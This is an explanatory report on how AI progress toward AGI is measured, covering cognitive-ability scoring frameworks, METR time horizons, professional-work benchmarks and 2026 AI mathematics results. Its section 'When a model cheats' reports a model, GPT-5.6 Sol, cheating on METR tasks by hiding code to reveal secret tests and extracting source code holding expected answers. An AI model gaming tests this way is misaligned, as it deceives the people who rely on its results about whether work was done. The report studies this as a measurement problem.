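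Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten broad abilities from this theory and divided the ten points for each among narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for example, has four points for linking new pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. In one test, the model must summarise the ending of a draft that the user showed it the day before. In another, it must format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week.

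| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | Finding patterns, working out unstated sorting rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
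| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Hallucination, some kinds of fluency |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Spatial reasoning, scanning, parts of perception |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | Rhythm, music, speech sounds |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

GPT-5 scored zero for storage because it could not form new lasting memories. It could still remember what a user had said a minute earlier. It earned full marks for holding text in working memory, and it could retrieve a great many facts from pretraining. Some people with amnesia have a similar problem. They remember their childhood and can hold a conversation, but the next day they don't remember having it.

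Ten points of GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because the version tested could not process images or sound. Another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. GPT-5 did best in the areas with the most written material, scoring 29 of the 30 available points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics.

These totals are imprecise because the framework specifies tasks but has no fixed set of questions. A person has to judge whether a model can do each task, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. To score 100%, a person would have to master everything on the list, from calculus to keeping a beat. Many well-educated adults would presumably score lower, so GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it had 57% of a typical adult's ability.

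### Equal weights and a zero

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, but they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Moderate changes to the weights make little difference to the total score. Leaving out any one ability would put GPT-5's total between 52% and 63%.

The decision to add the scores matters much more, because it lets a high score in one ability make up for a zero in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

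Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, Mₚ is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the result more. When p is 0, Mₚ is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product. Fourati's measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure, down from its total of 58% in an earlier version of the figures, and GPT-4 scores 7%, down from 27%.

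These numbers partly depend on an arbitrary choice. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Using 1% instead would give about 39% for the scores in the table. If GPT-5 had scored 30% for storage instead of 0%, its ordinary average would have risen by only three points, to 60%, but its geometric mean would have risen to 54%.

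Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak support because the 24% and the 18% measure different things. The puzzles also do not require long-term storage, so a model could master them while still scoring zero on storage.

How much a zero score should count depends on the work, so no single formula can settle it. Someone who could not form new memories might still translate a letter well, but could not manage a building project for a year. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total.

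### The gaps since GPT-5

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. The 57% score is therefore a year out of date, and some of the gaps that lowered it have probably narrowed.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) examines those gaps one by one. Khoja also co-wrote the framework. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, up from 43.8% for GPT-4o a year earlier, while people averaged 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a space, the score rose from 38.8% to 59.7%, still below the human average. Models also scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when given written descriptions of the pictures. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that much of the apparent weakness in reasoning was a weakness in seeing, and that ordinary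 engineering would probably fix it.

In 2026, Kelly and colleagues found errors on simple prompts, mostly ones involving images, which is consistent with the framework's findings about where models are weak. Hallucination has probably become less of a problem, judging by Gemini 4 Carbon's lead on AA-Omniscience, but that test does not use the framework's scale.

Khoja and Hiscott expected only long-term storage to need a breakthrough, roughly on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast. Long-term storage is worth ten points, so a model would need to earn more than half of them to score above 95%.

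### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind object that earlier frameworks lacked good comparisons with people. Their protocol, from March 2026, uses a different list of ten abilities. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They do not count speed as an ability, because it partly depends on hardware, but they recommend measuring it throughout.

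Under the protocol, researchers would write several private tasks for each faculty, varying in format and difficulty, and an independent body would check the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of these adults it outperformed.

This produces a separate percentage for each of the ten faculties and no total, so a high score for one cannot hide a low score for another. A system below the median for even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median for all ten would match at least half the people sampled in each, and one at the 99th percentile for all ten would match almost everyone in the sample. The percentages still depend on the tasks used to test each faculty. If a test of attention also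 required fast reading, a model could do well on it without having good attention.

As far as is publicly known, the protocol has produced no results. The profiles in Burnell and colleagues' paper describe three imaginary systems, and tests for several faculties did not exist when it came out. Google therefore offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The contest yielded new tests, and *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is an account by one of the prizewinners. But testing is only the first of the protocol's three stages, and the other two require human results and a finished profile.

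Both frameworks assume that categories developed for studying people also suit language models. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against this. The researchers gave 54 open-weight models written versions of 13 psychological experiments and compared the answers with data from the original human participants. When they grouped the tasks by the cognitive ability each supposedly measures, the groups predicted the models' scores no more reliably than random groups of the same size. A model's result on one memory task may therefore be a poor predictor of its result on another, which would make a single "memory" score hard to interpret.

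The experiments also included the n-back task, in which a participant sees a series of items and says whether each one matches the item a fixed number of places earlier. Some items are lures, which match an item a different number of places back. Both people and models wrongly reported a match more often for lures than for control items. But the models also made this error far more often than people on ordinary items, so they reproduced a well-known human error without performing like people overall. Most models' confidence ratings were worse than people's at separating right answers from wrong ones, and larger models were not consistently more like people. The study did not cover the leading commercial systems, so its results may not apply to them.

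### One general factor behind the benchmarks

Factor analysis can also treat each model like a person who has taken several tests. If models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single number can summarise most of the differences between models.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried this with 19 models and five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. It first rescales the scores so that each benchmark has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 5. It then finds the weighted combination of the five scores that varies most from model to model. The variance of that combination, λ₁, determines its share of the total:

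share = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄ + λ₅).

The other λs are the variances of four more combinations, each uncorrelated with the rest. Krakauer found that λ₁ was 4.50, so the general component accounted for 90% of the variance. In human tests, it usually accounts for 40% to 60%.

Such a high share does not prove that the models have one underlying ability. Newer models do better than older ones on nearly everything, which makes the scores rise together. When Krakauer removed this trend over time, the share fell to 77%. The models also learn from overlapping collections of web text, and adding more of it may improve a model's scores in both history and chemistry, even if the two have nothing else in common. Developers also train with the same well-known benchmarks in mind.

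Krakauer claims that the general component has weakened. On four of the benchmarks, its share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among the four later models, which included the first reasoning models. He suggests that models have begun to specialise.

The last figure comes from only four models, so one unusual model could change it greatly, and Krakauer accepts that four is too few for a statistical test. By then, models were also scoring near the maximum on several of the benchmarks, where much of the remaining variation is noise. A comparison using all five benchmarks, with seven models in each of the first two periods, is somewhat better evidence, and in it the share fell from 92% to 77%. But that sample is also small, and Krakauer found no statistically reliable evidence of a second component in any of the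 tests.

Krakauer argues that if models were approaching AGI, one component should account for a growing share of the variance. That does not follow from the usual definitions of AGI. The share depends on how models differ from one another, not on how capable they are. A group of uniformly poor models could have a share near 100%, and a group that answered every question correctly would have no variance to analyse. The method would also miss the weakness in long-term storage, because a storage test on which every model scored zero would add nothing to the differences between them.

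### Learning after training

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world" (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). He was referring to their weights, and he named continual learning as one of the hurdles to AGI.

In-context learning makes up for some of this, but its effect ends with the conversation. A harness can preserve more by saving notes, searching old documents for relevant passages or summarising a long history. These substitutes can be very effective, as Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results show. However, people finish those games in minutes, whereas a job may require someone to build on months of experience.

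*Continual Learning* argues that the limits of these substitutes become obvious at scale, and gives the example of a household robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. A written log would be enough for that robot, but notes work less well for knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as an editor's sense of which changes a certain author will accept. The system also has to predict what will matter later, and any detail it leaves out of a summary may be lost permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues add that processing a very long record takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention.

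Researchers disagree about whether to count such notes as memory. Under Burnell and colleagues' whole-system approach, a product would get credit for keeping good notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of long contexts in place of storage a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness. Yet one of their test questions requires the model to recall a shopping list, which would be easy with a saved file. A fairer test would check whether the system improves at a task over several weeks, because a list of facts would not be enough to pass it.

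The more direct solution is to keep training the model as people use it. A system that learned on the job in this way might also need less labelled practice beforehand. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older abilities. A model stores many skills in the same weights, and an update that improves one skill can spoil another. For a small training step, the effect on an old task is approximately

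change in old error ≈ −η (g_old · g_new).

Here η is the step size, and each g is a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the error on a task would change if each weight increased slightly. Training on the new task moves the weights in the direction opposite to g_new. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their dot product is positive and the error on the old task falls too. If they point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative and the error rises. If training a model on thousands of Portuguese contracts made it worse at programming, the training would continue to do damage because nothing in the contracts measures programming ability.

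Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, but this requires more computation and access to suitable old data. They can also penalise changes to the weights that matter most for older skills, though this leaves less room for new learning. Or they can freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such an add-on could serve as long-term memory if it were continually updated. Removing it would restore the original model, but the add-on itself could still forget earlier material as it learned new material.

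Companies mostly update their models' knowledge by training and releasing new versions. A new version may know about last year's events, but that is different from learning a customer's habits during the first week of use. Separate weights for each customer would allow that kind of learning, but companies would have to store and check a different model for each one. If all customers shared the same changing weights, one customer's secrets or mistakes could affect the answers others received.

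### The amount of data a learner needs

People also seem to learn from far less material than language models do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 95 million by the age of 13. Meta pretrained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion English words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

However, a model can discuss tax law, organic chemistry and medieval history in dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old can do. Much of its training text covers these extra subjects and languages, so the ratio exaggerates how much more text a model would need than a child would to learn only what the child knows.

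Children also learn from their senses. At a rough estimate of one megabyte a second, the eyes of a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours have sent the brain about 58 terabytes. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens come to 60 terabytes. But most visual data is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next, so equal numbers of bytes do not mean equal amounts of useful information. Children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason, so the volume of visual data cannot be the main explanation.

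*35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* suggests that evolution shaped people to learn efficiently, and gives the example of learning to drive in a few dozen hours. The human genome has about three billion letters of up to two bits each, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to store an education, but it could be enough to specify a brain that learns well. A comparison between people and language models that begins at a child's birth leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of selection that produced this brain.

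On this view, pretraining takes the place of both evolution and childhood, so it is fairer to compare a trained model with an adult when both face something new. Astra's play on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that models do much better in that comparison, though practice on similar games may have helped it. Learning to drive, learning a new job and solving a puzzle may also require different kinds of learning efficiency. *35 thoughts* itself treats efficient learning as several intertwined abilities.

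Learning something quickly and remembering it are separate abilities. A person who works out how to add in base 9 on Monday can usually still do it on Friday, and may find base 7 easier the following week. A model with fixed weights can pick up the method from a few examples just as fast, but without saved notes it needs the same examples again on Friday.

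## Long tasks and samples of paid work

Weak memory and occasional mistakes matter more in a job that takes a week than in one that takes a minute. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the length of tasks that models can complete, and have tested models on samples of paid work. On software tasks with a clear test of success, that length has grown from minutes to about a working week since 2023. Results on other paid work are less consistent and depend heavily on who sets the tasks and how strictly they grade them.

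### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model itself usually finishes several times faster, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works alone for 12 hours.

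The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable human times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

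The model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

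For Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β about 0.6, which puts the 80% horizon at roughly 70 minutes.

### From minutes to a working week

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
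| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The first five rows come from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. In March, METR (2026) corrected its fitting program, which had included a penalty on steep curves. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes it, unlike the figures above.

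The horizon's measured growth rate depends on the starting date. The horizon doubled about every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. At the slowest of these rates it grows less than fourfold in a year, and at the fastest about seventeenfold. The rate also depends on the tasks used. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131, because GPT-4's horizon was longer on that set and GPT-5's was shorter.

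Part of the apparent acceleration may come from how time horizons are measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for models. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in December 2024. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts o1's horizon at 40 minutes.

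Errors in the human times are less of a threat to the trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for guesswork about tasks nobody had finished, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and all of them could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the timed professionals were consistently slower or faster than typical ones. He could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the trend itself.

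### Running out of long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the task length at which it fails half the time. Its suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

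A few tasks can therefore change a result substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model had done very well on four published machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. *How to game the METR plot* raised a similar objection to the 2025 results, because METR had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons then fell.

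*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) presents METR's replacement task suite, which has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This doubling time is slightly longer than METR's 89 days but much shorter than the seven months in its original paper.

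These horizons apply to software and closely related research. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving and other fields and found similar exponential growth in many of them, from very different starting points. All these comparisons predate the 2026 models, whose results on visual tasks may be considerably better.

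### When a model cheats

Another weakness of automatic grading is that models can cheat. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested with METR's usual harness. In one task it revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its trial submissions, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a sound measurement.

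The lowest figure is the most useful to an employer, who would not accept a program that passes its tests by stealing the answers. But it may understate what Sol could have done without cheating, since a task on which a model cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the work. A small change in how cheating is scored could also move Sol from slightly behind Opus 4.6 to far ahead of every other model METR had tested. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

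### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued since 2023 that language models are bound to go wrong in long outputs. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot recover. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If the chance of an error at each token is one in a thousand, an answer of 100 tokens succeeds about 90% of the time and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time.

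Time horizons allow a rough test. If fatal errors arrive at a constant rate per hour of work, the chance of completing a task of length t is

(1/2)^(t/h),

where h is again the 50% horizon. The chance is 80% when t is 0.32 times h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR originally measured 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of only 0.09. Opus 4.6 has a ratio of about 0.10.

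These low ratios mean that models succeed on long tasks more often than LeCun's formula predicts from their success on short ones. METR's curve for Opus 4.5 gives a success rate of 80% on 27-minute tasks and 50% on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes. A model with a constant error rate that completed 80% of the shorter tasks would complete only 9% of the longer ones.

One explanation is that models correct their own mistakes. An agent that writes faulty code can run it, read the error message and try again, so a wrong token need not ruin the result. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

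The ratio could also be low even if the model never corrects its errors. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a model can do some kinds of task at almost any length and cannot do others at all, its average success rate will fall slowly as tasks get longer.

METR's method probably exaggerates the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and fitting those failures makes the logistic curve shallower. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon dropped to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon more than doubled, to at least 0.22. Errors in the estimated task lengths also lower the 80% horizon. The true ratio may therefore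 be closer to a third than the published ratio is.

So the evidence for self-correction is weaker than a ratio of 0.09 suggests. A bigger problem for LeCun's argument is that the error rate e can differ between models. If the rate is constant within a task, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes implies an 18% chance of a fatal error in each minute of human work, while Opus 4.6's implies less than 0.1%. Even if errors still compound, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 200 times as long as GPT-4's, and the formula gives no reason to expect this improvement to stop at any particular length.

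It does explain why a model with a long 50% horizon can be of little use to someone who needs near-certainty. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. With a constant error rate, Opus 4.6 would complete 10-minute tasks 99% of the time. Under METR's fitted curve, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 20 seconds. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, because measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 varied tasks of each length, almost all free of faults.

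### Work from professionals and freelancers

METR chose its tasks partly because a program could grade them. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, relies on human judges instead. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same field compared the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

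Parity on this test is a score somewhat above 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good professionals tied in a fifth of comparisons, each would match or beat the other 60% of the time. Scores of 71% and 83% are above parity on any plausible assumption about ties, but only for the tasks in the sample. OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal version with longer projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on this version. A gain of that size could leave the model well above or well below a professional.

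The Remote Labor Index, released a month after GDPval, produced very different results. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including architectural plans, animated videos and computer games. Half of them had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. Human graders judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. The agents tested were from 2025, and their successors are much more capable.

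Several differences between the two tests favoured models on GDPval. Most of its tasks required a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which a language model can produce from text and code. Many of the freelance projects required video, sound or three-dimensional models, and an agent had to operate specialised software and check how the result looked. GDPval's tasks were also shorter and came with written instructions and attached files. A freelance project could fail because of one corrupt file or missing part, however good the rest was.

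Strict grading like this can distinguish work that looks good from work that a client can use. Suppose a report has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. With partial credit, its average score would be 95%, but only 36% of its reports would meet every requirement. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, uses the stricter approach. A submission also scores zero on the test's main measure if it contains a serious factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI says that Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2, but a model can do that and still fail most of the assignments.

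Late in 2026, staff at Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from their own jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard the staff expected of an employee. Epoch's research is not typical of office work, and its staff judged the models against their own expectations. The result is still direct evidence that the models with the best test scores in late 2026 did not do satisfactory work for one employer.

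### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks that the company's own researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

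If we take three hours and six hours as the lengths of the two groups of tasks, we can use METR's curve to convert these figures into approximate horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. The 80% figures are very uncertain because they lie far outside the range of the data, but they agree with a more detailed analysis by Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google.

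Naam, a technology writer, concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. He calculates that they put the 80% horizon 33 times higher than OpenAI's data does and 41 times higher than Google's does. He argues that the gap is widening.

Some of the gap comes from different ways of counting hours. METR times people who are new to a project and compares its two-hour tasks to work for a recent hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code might need far less time, up to ten times less by an estimate Naam cites. At that ratio, a working week of METR's tasks would take an experienced insider about four hours, which is not far above the 50% horizon at OpenAI. At 80% reliability, a tenfold adjustment would explain most of Naam's gap, but the forecasts would still be about three times OpenAI's figure and four times Google's. Agents at OpenAI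 have become much better at completing several hours of work some of the time, but their reliability on short tasks has improved far more slowly.

### Goals, context and responsibility

Some of the remaining difference comes from parts of a job that are hard to test. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin draws on METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. A program could grade all of the original tasks, and none involved working with or against anyone else. Few required careful use of a limited resource, and few had severe consequences for a single mistake. METR also found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests graded it.

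This selection favours current models in particular. If a program can grade a task, a company can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning. METR therefore expects such tests to overstate performance at work unless they are more realistic than the company's own training tasks. The November update tried to correct for this by including tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report by MIT Technology Review that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. This result would be more informative with a human comparison, since they might reject most designs by people as well. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

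Even in these tasks, someone has already decided what needs doing. Lee notes that workers often have to work that out themselves, that the goal may change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the job was done well. An accountant preparing a company's annual accounts may know from last year that one department always reports late, ask a colleague about an odd payment, and refuse to sign until the answer makes sense. A test that supplies all the correct figures leaves out most of this. It also leaves out responsibility, because the model's score is final once it is graded and the model never has to answer for a mistake found six months later, as the accountant would.

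## Results from systems in use

Since September 2026, AI companies have announced solutions to mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. These results are better evidence than a benchmark score in one respect, because a model could not have memorised the answers. But they are worse evidence in that a company can announce its successes without reporting its failures, which a benchmark would count. People may also have picked a promising problem and steered the model towards the answer.

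### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it does not have to. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that shrinks as it spins faster. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its energy stays finite.

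On 1 September, OpenAI's staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set an unreleased model, stronger than GPT-6 Astra, to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the web. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. When about 100 agents solved a similar problem for fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the start. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost of the computation at $6 million to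 $10 million.

On this account, people directed the search and the agents found the mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University doubts that the agents found it unaided. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year and kept their drafts in Codex. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions and got no answer. In a statement, OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

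GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean, and mathematicians accept the result mainly because the code passes Lean's checks. The 166-page written version is much harder to assess. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the written proof do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does prove the result, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

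The outside force is a more serious limitation. The official problem allows one, but Scientific American reports that many experts had in mind a fluid with nothing pushing it. Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed on 20 November to have proved the stronger result, which uses no outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released five days later, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

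### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and sorted them into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

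These results are better evidence than the Navier–Stokes proof of what a model can do without help. OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average cost at $100 to $1,000. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists a partial result towards the Riemann Hypothesis and a special case of the Hodge conjecture as exceptions to the standard procedure.

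It is less clear who chose the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that some are so specialised that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them, and suspect that the model did. That would be impressive, because most tests of AI don't measure the ability to find a good question. But a model that chooses its own questions can also pick easy ones that nobody had bothered to answer.

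A problem labelled "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found published solutions that the owner of a website listing the problems had missed.

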